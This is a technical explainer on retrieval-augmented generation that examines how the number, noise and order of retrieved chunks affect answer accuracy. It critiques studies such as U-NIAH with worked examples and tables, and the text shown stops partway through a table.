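# How the number, noise and order of retrieved chunks affect answer accuracy in retrieval-augmented generation

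## What are retrieval noise and retrieval order?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds pieces of text in a collection and places them in a language model's prompt before the model answers a question. Organisations use RAG to supply facts that the model's training did not cover, such as internal policies or recent news, without retraining the model, and to make invented answers less likely. Some of the retrieved text does not contain evidence needed for the answer, and this text is called retrieval noise. Retrieval order is the sequence in which the pieces appear in the prompt. Both can affect whether the answer is correct, even when the prompt contains all the necessary evidence.

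### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into chunks (many papers call them "passages"), short stretches of text that the system stores and retrieves as units. The default chunk size in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide is 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. A token is a word or part of a word. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (Yu, Xu and Akkiraju, 2024) used 128-token chunks without overlap, and *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) split Wikipedia into 100-word passages. Ten chunks can therefore mean 1,000 words in one system and 8,000 tokens in another, so chunk counts from different studies are not directly comparable.

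An embedding model then turns every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too. The retriever, the component that searches, compares the question's vector q with each chunk's vector c, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors leaves only the angle between them. The value is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. With toy vectors of two numbers each, q = (1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8) give 0.6. (Some retrievers, including the main one in *The Power of Noise*, skip the division and rank by the dot product alone.)

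OpenAI gives an example with real scores for the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 0.65, although it shares no words with the question. A sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon scores 0.43, and one about eating a moon cake scores 0.28. The ranking is right, but the second-ranked sentence, about Armstrong, doesn't help with the date.

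After scoring the chunks, the retriever sorts them and keeps some. Top-K retrieval keeps the K most similar chunks, with K fixed in advance. OpenAI's service returns ten by default and up to 50 on request. A pipeline can also set a minimum score, or add chunks in order of similarity until they fill a chosen share of the context length, which is the amount of text set aside for the prompt.

*From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes two optional stages around the search. Before the search, a rewriter rephrases the question. Afterwards, a reranker, usually a second model, takes the question together with the retrieved chunks and re-estimates how relevant each chunk is. It then reorders the list and passes on only the top few. The "best match" in such a pipeline is the chunk with the highest reranker score.

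Finally, the system joins the pieces into one prompt and passes it to the reader, the language model that writes the answer. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual layout as instruction, then chunks, then question, written [I ‖ C ‖ Q]. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* instead recommends putting the documents before both the instructions and the question when the material exceeds about 20,000 tokens. In both layouts, the question follows the chunks.

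### Kinds of chunk, and how to count them

A gold chunk is one that the experimenter knows to contain the evidence for the correct answer. A distractor, or hard negative, resembles the question but does not contain the answer. *The Power of Noise* gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, for which a passage giving the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse is a distractor. A random chunk comes from the collection without regard to the question. Retrievers return distractors because they rank chunks by resemblance to the question, whereas random chunks mostly get into prompts because an experimenter adds them.

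The word "noise" is slippery here. Cuconasu and colleagues sometimes reserve it for random documents, whereas retrieval noise in the wider sense covers every chunk without needed evidence, distractors included. Xiong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *U-NIAH*, a study that plants facts in long filler text and tests whether a model finds them, use the wider sense and define

noise ratio = (chunks without needed evidence) / (all chunks in the prompt)

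Search research has two older measures, recall and precision. Retrieval recall is the share of the needed evidence that the retrieved chunks contain. Precision is the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant, so the noise ratio is one minus precision when "relevant" means "contains needed evidence". *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) also reports HITS@k, the percentage of questions with at least one relevant passage among the top k. This measure is adequate when one passage is enough to answer the question, but it overstates retrieval success when the answer needs several.

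All of these numbers depend on who labelled the chunks. *The Power of Noise* defines the gold passage as the one that the original dataset pairs with the question. Other passages in its collection of 21 million may well contain the same answer, and the study calls these "relevant" but not gold. Counting every non-gold passage as noise would therefore overstate the noise ratio. In the 2025 paper, a language model labels each passage by reading it alongside the known answer, which avoids incomplete labels but introduces the model's own mistakes. Planting facts in the collection avoids most of these problems but makes the collection artificial.

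### A worked example

Suppose someone asks, "When did the Corvane Bridge open, and who designed it?" and the retriever returns five chunks. (The bridge and the scores are invented.)

| Chunk | Text | Similarity | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Corvane Bridge opened to traffic in May 1931. | 0.81 | Gold |
| B | Ruth Keane designed the Corvane Tunnel, which opened in 1958. | 0.74 | Distractor |
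| C | Tomas Vail drew up the plans for the Corvane Bridge. | 0.66 | Gold |
| D | Repainting the Corvane Bridge takes eleven months. | 0.58 | Distractor |
| E | The museum in Corvane closes on Mondays. | 0.31 | Weak distractor |

Three of the five chunks contain none of the needed evidence, so the noise ratio is 3/5 = 0.6 and precision is 0.4. Recall is 2/2 = 1. If the pipeline had kept only chunk A, the noise ratio would have been 0, but recall would have fallen to 1/2 and the reader could not have named the designer from the prompt. Keeping three chunks gives full recall with a noise ratio of 1/3. HITS@1 is lenient, as mentioned above, because it counts the question as a success based on the first chunk alone.

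The ratio doesn't account for the number of chunks or how misleading each one is. A prompt twenty times as long, with sixty useless chunks out of a hundred, would also have a ratio of 0.6. Chunk B, which has the wrong name and year, counts as much as chunk E, though B seems far more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

Here are the two prompts that the same five chunks produce, read from top to bottom.

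| Place | Most-similar-first | Most-similar-last |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the question from the passages below. | Answer the question from the passages below. |
| 1 | A: bridge opened in May 1931 | E: museum closes on Mondays |
| 2 | B: Keane designed the tunnel, 1958 | D: repainting takes eleven months |
| 3 | C: Vail planned the bridge | C: Vail planned the bridge |
| 4 | D: repainting takes eleven months | B: Keane designed the tunnel, 1958 |
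| 5 | E: museum closes on Mondays | A: bridge opened in May 1931 |
| Question | When did the Corvane Bridge open, and who designed it? | When did the Corvane Bridge open, and who designed it? |

In most-similar-first order, the best match, chunk A, is farthest from the question, with four chunks in between, while in most-similar-last order it is right next to the question. Order can matter because readers show positional bias, which means they tend to use a chunk more or less depending on its position, often least in the middle of the prompt (the "lost-in-the-middle" effect). But reversing the order leaves chunk C, which holds half the answer, in third place and keeps the misleading chunk B next to A.

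### Conflicting names for the two orders

These arrangements have no settled names. Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) call most-similar-first order "Sequential" and most-similar-last order "Inverse". *Searching for Best Practices in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) uses "forward" and "reverse" for the same pair, and adds "sides", which puts relevant material at the head and tail. "Ascending" and "descending" are easy to mix up. Xiong and colleagues, for example, define their "Norm" order as descending relevance in one place and as ascending similarity in another. "Sequential" is also ambiguous, because it could describe chunks in the order they appear in the source document, a different arrangement that Yu and colleagues tested against the usual most-similar-first order.

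Other studies vary the position of a single chunk. Mazuryk and colleagues use "far", "mid" and "near" to describe the distance between the gold chunk and the question, and they fill the remaining places with distractors or random chunks. A result about "near" placement therefore applies to a known gold chunk, which a retriever might not have ranked first.

"Most-similar-first" and "most-similar-last" are clumsier than any of these labels but harder to misread. Using them assumes that the question comes at the end of the prompt. If the question came at the top, the best match in most-similar-first order would be the chunk nearest to it, and any finding about closeness to the question would apply to the opposite label.

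### How to score an answer

Accuracy figures also depend on what counts as correct. The strictest method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals the reference answer, usually after minor clean-up of capitals and punctuation. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets no credit for writing "93.5%" when the reference is "93.5". On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, the model Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% by exact match and 84.6% when another language model judged its answers.

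Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, here the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "May 1931", the correct answer "It opened to traffic in May 1931" has P = 2/7 and R = 1, so its F1 is about 0.44. The wrong answer "May 1958" has P = R = 1/2 and scores higher, with an F1 of 0.5, because it is shorter.

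*The Power of Noise* and its reproduction by Mazuryk and colleagues use answer inclusion, which marks an output as correct if it contains at least one accepted answer string. This method no longer penalizes long sentences, but it can still reject paraphrases and partial names, such as "Roosevelt" when the list has only "President Roosevelt". It can also accept an answer that gives two alternatives, such as "either 1931 or 1958" when one of those years is right. If the system cuts the reader off after 15 tokens, as in both studies' original set-up, an answer with a long preamble may be marked wrong because it ends before the accepted string.

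In the fourth method, a language model grades the output by comparing its meaning with that of the reference. The judge prompt in *RIT-RAG* (2026), for instance, tells the model to accept different phrasing and extra correct detail, and to reject vague answers that do not address the question. Some studies use a graded scale instead of a right-or-wrong verdict. *U-NIAH* uses scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, where 10 means that the answer agrees with the reference and 7 that it has minor omissions. An average on such a scale is not a percentage of correct answers. In *U-NIAH*, an average of 8.5 could mean that half the answers were complete and half had minor omissions.

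Judge models agree with people much better than word matching does. Ho and colleagues had people label 1,288 answers and found an average correlation with those labels of 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of three judge models. The weakest judge, a much smaller model, reached 0.65, and judges did worse on job titles than on numbers. *ListQA* (2026) more recently checked its judge on questions whose answers are lists. The judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 list items and was, if anything, slightly strict.

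However, a model judge can correlate perfectly with human graders while marking every answer one grade too high. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judge models and found that 36 correlated strongly with people, but only 27 reached its top tier once the test also measured agreement item by item. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that it remains open whether model judges can reliably separate strong search systems that differ by small margins. The same doubt seems fair for RAG answers, where two orders of the same chunks may score only a point or two apart.

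A scoring error that affects every condition equally has little effect on comparisons between prompts, but one that varies with the amount of noise or the order of the chunks can bias them. If extra chunks make a reader model's answers wordier or more hesitant, exact-match scores will fall partly because the answers are longer, and a judge may mark down hesitant answers even when their facts are right.

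None of the four methods checks where the answer came from. Naveed and colleagues describe a chatbot whose retriever missed the section defining "GDPR". The chatbot still explained correctly what the term stands for, because the reader had learned it in training. All four methods would count that answer as a success, and the retrieval failure would show up only on a question the reader could not answer from its training.

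## What happens when the context is filled with top-K, half-length or full-length chunks?

A model that already knows an answer can respond correctly even when retrieval fails, as the GDPR chatbot did. To avoid this problem in *U-NIAH*, Xiong and colleagues had several language models write text about Starlight Academy, a fictional school of magic, and inserted facts that no model could have seen in training. They then compared prompts containing a fixed number of chunks, enough chunks to fill half the context, and enough to fill all of it.

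More text helped in some cases and hurt in others. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a tradeoff in which extra chunks add evidence the retriever would otherwise have missed, but also add noise. This explanation fits some of their scores well but doesn't fit others at all.

The experiment dates from March 2025. A journal version followed in 2026 in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, according to IR Anthology's *Yun Xiong* page. The experiment used four readers, which were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion and 72 billion). All four are far behind the strongest models of late 2026.

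### Planting the needles

*U-NIAH* is a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the planted facts are the needles. The best-known early version, by Greg Kamradt, hid a single fact. LangChain's *Multi Needle in a Haystack* extended the test to several facts in 2024, because RAG systems often have to collect more than one. In one run, GPT-4 read 24,800 tokens containing ten "secret" pizza ingredients and named four of them.

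Xiong and colleagues kept LangChain's three-ingredient version and wrote harder cases. They compared the filling methods on three cases, all with needles about a sentence long.

| Needles | What the question asks for | Part of the answer | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Secret ingredients of the perfect pizza | Figs, prosciutto | 5 |
| 7 | Colours of a magical rainbow | Crimson essence, emerald liquid | 10 |
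| 15 | Compulsory first-year courses at the academy | Basic Potion Making, Elemental Magic Control | 20 |

The cases differ in more than the number of needles. The pizza question concerns real food, so what the reader model learned in training can interfere. In one answer, the model listed all three ingredients correctly but then called the list a mistake because people don't usually put them on pizza. The course question has courses from later years as built-in distractors. Each needle count has only one question, so a difference in results between 3 and 15 needles could come from the questions themselves rather than the number of needles.

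The source texts ran from about 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. The experimenters placed the first needle at a chosen depth d₁ and spread the others over the remaining text. For k needles in filler of length H, the i-th needle goes at

dᵢ = d₁ + (i − 1)(H − d₁) / k

When the first of three needles was 10% of the way into the text, the other two were at 40% and 70%. The first needle's depth varied from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. At 100%, all the needles were together at the end of the text, just before the question.

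A judge model then scored the answers on the uneven scale from 1 to 10 described earlier.

### Three ways to fill the prompt

The software split each source text into 600-token chunks with a 100-token overlap, and an OpenAI embedding model ranked them by similarity to the question. In the top-K setting, the reader received the 5, 10 or 20 most similar chunks, depending on the case. Half-length filling added chunks in order of similarity until they took up half of the context, and full-length filling continued until the context was full.

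How noisy are these prompts? Take a 64,000-token source with three needles, and assume that the context to be filled is as long as the source, that the retriever finds all three needles, and that each needle lies in exactly one chunk of its own. A new chunk starts every 500 tokens, so the source yields about 128 chunks. Ignoring the small amount of space that the instructions take up, the prompts look like this:

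| Setting | Chunks in the prompt | Tokens | Chunks without a needle | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 | 5 | 3,000 | 2 | 40% |
| Half-length | 53 | 31,800 | 50 | 94% |
| Full-length | 106 | 63,600 | 103 | 97% |

The ratio increases most from top-5 to half-length. Going from half to full length doubles the amount of noise but raises the ratio by only three points, because it is already close to its maximum.

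This calculation applies to nine of the ten depths. At the tenth, the needles are next to each other and may all fit in one chunk, which would give the top-5 prompt a noise ratio of 80%.

Counting by chunks also understates how much irrelevant text the reader gets. Xiong and colleagues report that their short needles are 50 to 100 tokens long, so at least five-sixths of a typical gold chunk is irrelevant. In the top-5 prompt, at most 300 of the 3,000 tokens are evidence.

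Noise ratios fall as the number of needles rises. With seven needles, they are 30% for top-10, 87% for half-length and 93% for full-length, and with fifteen they are 25%, 72% and 86%. The 15-needle prompts are therefore the least noisy by this measure, but they get the lowest scores. A question with fifteen parts is hard for other reasons, so noise ratios are a poor guide when comparing prompts with different numbers of needles.

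Full-length filling puts 106 of the 128 chunks in the prompt. Because neighbouring chunks overlap, some text from the 22 rejected chunks gets in too, so the prompt contains around 85% of the source, some of it twice. The retriever excludes little and mostly re-sorts the source text by similarity, which breaks up the original sequence.

In *U-NIAH*, the later chunks in a full-length prompt are whatever else the source happened to contain. In a collection of millions of chunks, however, the best 106 may all closely resemble the question, so the prompt would be full of distractors.

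In *Haystack Engineering* (2025), Li, Fu and colleagues similarly criticise needle tests in general, which they say often use random distractors instead of the biased output of real retrievers. Their benchmark draws on all of English Wikipedia and uses distractors ranked by several kinds of retriever. The ten models they tested still lost significant performance as the context grew. This makes it less likely that the harm from long contexts is just an artefact of planted text, though it doesn't show whether half-length filling would beat top-K in such a collection.

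### In short texts, top-K can be the largest setting

When the source is short, top-K can give the reader more text than half-length filling. Twenty chunks take up 12,000 tokens, so top-20 supplies more text whenever the source is shorter than 24,000 tokens. For top-10 the threshold is 12,000 tokens, and for top-5 it is 6,000.

In the 15-needle case, a 4,000-token source yields about eight chunks. Top-20 takes all of them, full-length filling has room for six, and half-length filling has room for three. If the first needle is near the start, the needles are about 240 tokens apart, so the three chunks in half-length filling, which cover 1,800 tokens, cannot contain all fifteen, however good the retriever is.

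The crossover affects how to interpret the scores, because the shortest range that Xiong and colleagues report, 0 to 16K tokens, includes sources on both sides of it for top-5 and top-10 but only sources below it for top-20.

### The scores

Each figure below is an average judge score. The highest score in each row is in bold.

| Case | Source length (tokens) | Top-K | Half-length | Full-length |
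|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 needles (pizza) | 0–16K | **9.95** | 9.23 | 9.67 |
| | 16K–32K | **9.77** | 8.17 | 9.14 |
| | 32K–64K | **10.00** | 7.96 | 9.42 |
| | 64K–128K | **9.49** | 7.93 | 8.39 |
| 7 needles (rainbow) | 0–16K | **9.43** | 8.56 | 8.67 |
| | 16K–32K | 8.18 | **8.45** | 8.10 |
| | 32K–64K | 7.56 | **8.65** | 7.71 |
| | 64K–128K | 7.20 | **8.06** | 7.07 |
| 15 needles (courses) | 0–16K | **8.40** | 7.61 | 7.23 |
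| | 16K–32K | 7.21 | **7.53** | 6.67 |
| | 32K–64K | 6.83 | **7.00** | 6.03 |
| | 64K–128K | 6.71 | **6.86** | 5.25 |

With three needles, top-K scores highest at every length, with a perfect score at 32K to 64K tokens. With seven or fifteen needles, top-K scores highest only in the shortest range, and half-length filling scores highest above 16K tokens. Full-length filling never scores highest.

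Xiong and colleagues summarise the two larger cases by ranking half-length filling first, top-K second and full-length third. This ranking fits the 7-needle averages of 8.43, 8.09 and 7.89, but it overlooks exceptions at the shortest range in both cases. Full-length filling also scores slightly higher than top-K with seven needles at 32K to 64K.

### Evidence gained against noise added

Across the three filling methods combined, Xiong and colleagues report "retrieval completeness" of 99.03% with 3 needles, 90.78% with 7 and 79.59% with 15. They don't define the term exactly, but it probably means the share of tests in which the retriever found every needle, because the three shortfalls from 100% average 10.2%, almost the same as the 10.18% of tests that they attribute to incomplete retrieval. Average retrieval recall, the share of needles found, would then be higher than completeness. The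 lowest recall was 40%, or 6 of 15 needles, in a source of about 127,000 tokens.

Most of the failures occurred under top-K, which is unsurprising because top-20 has only five spare places when there are 15 needles, and a needle in the overlap between two chunks can take up two places. If the three methods had the same number of tests and all the failures occurred under top-K, its completeness would be about 97% with 3 needles, 72% with 7 and 39% with 15. These are the lowest values compatible with the combined figures. The true values are somewhat higher, because some failures must have occurred under half-length filling in short sources.

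If this explanation is right, top-5 retrieval finds nearly everything in the 3-needle case, so more chunks can only add noise. With seven or fifteen needles, top-K retrieval often misses some. Filling half the context picks up the missing needles but adds noise, and filling all of it adds still more noise with little or no further evidence.

As the source grows beyond 16K tokens, the top-K score falls from 8.18 to 7.20 with seven needles and from 7.21 to 6.71 with fifteen. The prompt stays the same length, so the loss has to come from which chunks the retriever selected. One likely cause is missing needles. Another, which Xiong and colleagues mention, is that a longer source is more likely to contain strong distractors.

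The other pattern is that scores can fall when the prompt grows from half to full length. The full-length prompt contains every chunk in the half-length prompt, so it cannot contain less evidence. With fifteen needles, the score drops at every source length, by 0.38 points in the shortest range and by 1.61 in the longest. With seven needles, it drops by 0.35 to 0.99 points at source lengths above 16K. The extra chunks clearly did harm in these cases, but they double both the prompt length and the amount of noise, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

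The shortest range also fits, for a reason that Xiong and colleagues don't give. Top-K wins there with fifteen needles, but this doesn't show that a shorter prompt is better, because top-20 supplied more text than half-length filling throughout the range, and supplied the full text of the shortest sources.

### Where the explanation fails

With three needles, half-length filling scores below full-length filling at every source length. The gap is 0.44 points in the shortest range and 1.46 at 32K to 64K. Averaged over the four ranges, half-length filling scores 8.32 and full-length filling 9.16. Added noise cannot explain the lower half-length scores, because the full-length prompt contains all the noise in the half-length prompt and the same amount again.

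Half-length filling missed too few needles to explain its lower average score. Even if all the incomplete retrievals in this case fell on half-length filling, about 3% of its tests would have lacked a needle, assuming the three methods had equally many tests. An answer can lose at most nine points on the judge's scale, so these misses could have lowered the average by less than 0.3 points, compared with the actual gap of about 0.8.

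Neither side of the trade-off explains this result. The pizza question's clash with ordinary knowledge may play a part, but it's unclear why it would hurt more in a half-full prompt than in a full one. Swapping the half-length and full-length columns for this case alone would produce a steady decline from top-K to full-length, so it's conceivable that they were mislabelled. That is a guess, and rerunning the published code would test it. Until someone does that, the 3-needle case is decent evidence that five chunks were enough for this question, but it does little to show that harm grows steadily with the number of chunks.

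The 15-needle case has a milder problem. Top-K and half-length filling are about tied on a plain average over the four ranges, at 7.29 and 7.25. Leaving out the shortest range is reasonable given the crossover, but half-length filling then leads by only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.15 points as the source gets longer. That lead should grow, because the extra recall should help most in the longest sources, where top-K misses the most needles. With seven needles the lead does grow at first, from 0.27 to 1.09 points, before slipping to 0.86.

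One plausible reason is that the readers failed to use much of the extra evidence, since they often left out courses even when every needle was in the prompt. The judge's scale may also hide some of the gain, because an answer with 12 of the 15 courses and one with 14 could both get a 7 for minor omissions. Counting the courses in each answer would have been more sensitive than a five-step grade.

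### Which order did each setting use?

The experimenters also varied the order of the chunks. The paper's definitions of "Norm" order conflict, as mentioned earlier, and its conclusion refers to "chronological" ordering, although nothing in the test has a date. However, its descriptions of placement are consistent. The best match is farthest from the question in "Norm" order and closest in "Rev" order, so "Norm" means most-similar-first and "Rev" means most-similar-last.

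A more serious uncertainty is whether Xiong and colleagues tested all three filling methods in both orders. They write of "four additional experimental settings", which could mean that they tested half-length and full-length filling in both orders, but top-K only with the most similar chunks first. If they had tested every method equally often in both orders, the average score over the three methods would equal the average over the two orders. With three needles at 16K to 32K tokens, however, the filling scores average 9.03 and the order scores 8.66, so the design was unbalanced in some way.

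Most-similar-last order usually lowered the scores in this experiment. If top-K never ran in that order, it avoided a penalty that affected the other two methods. Its lead with three needles would then be partly due to order, and the table would understate how well half-length filling did with seven and fifteen needles. The gap between half-length and full-length filling would still be puzzling, because both methods would have run in both orders.

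## How many chunks should be retrieved?

*U-NIAH* compares only three filling methods, which is too few to find the best amount of text. Other researchers have raised K in smaller steps, and several found that accuracy rises, stays nearly flat over a wide range and then falls. With some reader models, however, accuracy didn't fall at any K tested, and some questions need far more chunks than the usual values of K provide.

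### Splitting accuracy into two cases

Either the top K chunks contain all the evidence that a question needs or they don't, so a system's accuracy is a weighted average of the two cases:

accuracy(K) = R(K)u(K) + (1 − R(K))g(K)

Here R(K) is the chance that the retrieved chunks contain all the evidence needed, and u(K) is the reader's accuracy when they do. g(K) is its accuracy when some evidence is missing and it must rely on its training, partial evidence or luck. R(K) equals the average retrieval recall when every question needs only one chunk, and is usually lower when questions need several.

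R never falls as K increases, because the top 20 chunks include the top 5. But u tends to fall, because chunks further down the list are more likely to be noise. The invented numbers below show how these two effects can produce a peak in accuracy.

| K | R | u | g | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
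| 100 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

If g stays constant, moving from K to a larger K′ changes accuracy by

(R′ − R)(u′ − g) − R(u − u′)

where R′ and u′ are the values at K′. The first term is the gain on questions whose evidence has just arrived. The second is the loss on questions that already had their evidence and now have more noise as well. From 5 to 20 chunks, the gain is 0.086 and the loss 0.075, so accuracy inches up. From 20 to 100, the gain is only 0.039 and the loss 0.088. By then few questions are left to rescue, and nearly all the others are exposed to the extra noise.

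If u fell more slowly, from 0.90 to 0.89, 0.87 and 0.85, accuracy would rise at every step instead of peaking earlier, and would reach 0.81 at K = 100.

The formula holds by definition, so experiments can't refute it, but they can test why u falls. Noise is one possible cause, and the changing mix of questions is another. A question whose evidence ranks sixtieth is probably harder than one whose evidence ranks first, and it counts towards u only once K is large. So u could fall even if noise did no harm.

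### The inverted U

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) varied K on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The four readers were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The two retrievers were BM25, an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the question, and e5, an embedding model. At K = 40, recall was 0.90 with e5 and 0.73 with BM25.

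As more chunks were retrieved with e5, the accuracy of every reader model rose and then either fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell slightly. Jin and colleagues describe both patterns as an inverted U, with an earlier peak and a faster fall for e5, the stronger retriever.

This doesn't make the weaker retriever the better choice. With Gemma 2 9B, one of the readers, accuracy with e5 stayed above roughly 0.47 at every K up to 40, while accuracy with BM25 never got much above 0.42. The formula would also predict the earlier peak even if both retrievers' noise were equally harmful. A strong retriever brings R close to its ceiling within a few chunks, so more chunks can add little to R, and the loss term is larger because it is multiplied by R.

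Jin and colleagues suspected that the stronger retriever's mistakes were also more misleading, so they ran a second test. Each prompt contained one gold passage and a varying number of others, which came from e5, BM25, a third retriever called Contriever, or a random draw. Because every prompt had the gold passage, R was 1 and accuracy equaled u. The questions were also the same at every prompt length, so a changing mix of questions could not explain a decline in accuracy.

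Accuracy still generally declined as the number of distractors grew, and e5's distractors lowered it more than BM25's or random passages did. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but not distractors. This is good evidence that noise itself lowers u, at least for these four-way mixes and these fairly old readers. The decline may be smaller in ordinary use, where a longer list often adds more passages that contain the answer.

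In the first experiment, accuracy also stayed below recall at every K. With e5 and 40 passages, recall was 0.90 and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy was at most about 0.54. Even if all of its correct answers came from prompts that contained the evidence, u was no higher than 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60, so the reader failed on at least 40% of the questions it had the evidence for. Better retrieval, by comparison, could raise recall by at most ten points.

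### A wide, nearly flat middle

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) reached a more relaxed conclusion in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They took 500 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, a dataset whose questions call for information from several sources. Eleven reader models answered all 1,500 questions with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 Wikipedia chunks, ordered most similar first, most similar last and randomly.

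Instead of comparing averages, they checked what happened to individual questions. For size robustness, a question passes at a given K if the answer is at least as good as at every smaller K. For order robustness, the score is

1 − 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the question's results over the three orders, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A third measure counts how often an answer with retrieval is at least as good as one without. All eleven readers scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues infer that developers needn't worry much about the number or order of chunks.

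That seems too generous, because a question that a reader gets wrong at every K passes the size test, and one that it gets wrong in every order receives the full order score. A high size score shows that extra chunks rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one, but not that they helped.

An average order score of 90% is also less good than it sounds. When the same chunks lead to a right answer in some of the three orders and a wrong one in others, σ is 0.47 and the question scores about 0.06. An average of 90% therefore means that this happens in roughly one case in nine. Some of these changes cancel out in a plain accuracy figure, as do some of the changes between values of K. Cao and colleagues warn that such trade-offs make a system's answers unpredictable.

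Larger reader models were not reliably more robust. Llama 3.1 70B scored lower overall than the 8B version, mainly because of the comparison with no retrieval. A model that answers more questions correctly without retrieval has more correct answers that retrieval can turn into wrong ones.

Two sweeps from 2026 also found little change across moderate values of K. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3 8B reader on research papers about catalytic materials and immunology adjuvants (substances that strengthen a vaccine's effect). It measured how similar each answer was to the reference, on a scale up to 100.

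| K | Catalytic materials | Immunology adjuvants |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 57.50 | 53.58 |
| 1 | 60.22 | 60.01 |
| 3 | 61.14 | 60.63 |
| 5 | 60.38 | 60.78 |
| 7 | 60.31 | 60.48 |
| 9 | 60.70 | 60.59 |

They interpret this as a rise and then a decline, with the best K at 3 for materials and 5 for adjuvants. But from K = 3 onwards, the scores differ by less than one point, and the materials score rises again at K = 9. It is safer to conclude that the first chunk made most of the difference and that retrieving 3 to 9 chunks worked about equally well.

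Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, tested a wider range of chunk counts. Their system answers questions about long histories of conversations and tasks by searching the raw text in 256-token chunks. A reranker sorts the 128 closest chunks, and the reader gets the top 15 by default. With 15 chunks, the system scored 48.3% on a benchmark of 2,071 questions. Using 5, 10, 30 or 60 chunks instead changed the score by at most 1.3 points. The score fell by 11.7 points with one chunk and by 14.6 points with 120.

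Bao and colleagues also held K at 15 and varied the chunk size from 128 to 1,024 tokens. The reader got up to eight times as much text, yet the score changed by less than 0.3 points. Across the two tests, this system's score stayed roughly flat from about 1,300 to 15,000 tokens, then dropped somewhere between 15,000 and 31,000. The loss at K = 120 came mostly from questions about long-range understanding and conflicting information, the latter plausibly because retrieving more chunks brings in more outdated statements.

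Accuracy can stay nearly flat over a middle range of K because a rise in R offsets a fall in u. In the invented example, R rises by 13 points between K = 5 and K = 20 and u falls by 10, so accuracy differs by only one point. A developer whose system is in this range can choose the smaller K to save money, but improving either the retriever or the reader could still raise accuracy a good deal.

### A case where extra chunks did no harm

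Sometimes a few extra chunks do not reduce accuracy. In *Q-RAG*, Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues (2025) trained a retriever that picks chunks one at a time, choosing each based on those it has already picked. They gave three Qwen3 readers between two and five chunks for each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions. All figures are percentages, and those for the readers are exact-match scores.

| Chunks | All supporting chunks found | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
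|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.2 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 50.4 |
| 3 | 93.5 | 48.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| 4 | 96.2 | 49.3 | 57.7 | 51.3 |
| 5 | 97.8 | 48.1 | 58.4 | 51.2 |

HotpotQA questions typically need two chunks, so about three of the five in the longest prompts were noise. The only notable drop was 1.2 points, for the smallest reader. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that, within a reasonable range, accuracy depends on finding the right chunks and noise doesn't degrade it.

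The range from two to five chunks is narrow, since Cao and colleagues started at five. The results could also hide some harm from noise. From two to five chunks, R rose by 14.6 points, but the 14B reader gained only 2.8. For u to have stayed the same, that reader must have answered about 40% of questions correctly when a supporting chunk was missing. That's plausible, because the prompt would often still have contained the other supporting chunk, and Li and colleagues report that Qwen3 8B answered 28.7% of a HotpotQA sample correctly with no retrieval. If the true figure was much lower than 40%, though, noise cancelled part of the gain.

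### When a small K must fail

If the evidence never reaches the prompt, the reader can answer correctly only by already knowing the answer or guessing it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how large K has to be for the evidence to reach the prompt. The researchers inserted facts into long texts made from books, split the texts into short lines and ranked the lines by similarity to the question.

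In one of the inserted sentences, a character called Stuart has been vegan for years. A one-hop question asks which character cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-hop version asks who cannot eat brandade, so answering it also requires knowing that brandade contains fish. The sentence about Stuart has little in common with the word "brandade", and a similarity search cannot infer that connection.

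The figures below are the smallest K that captured all the evidence for every test question, averaged over three texts of each length.

| Text length (characters) | Chunks in the text | K for one-hop questions | K for two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
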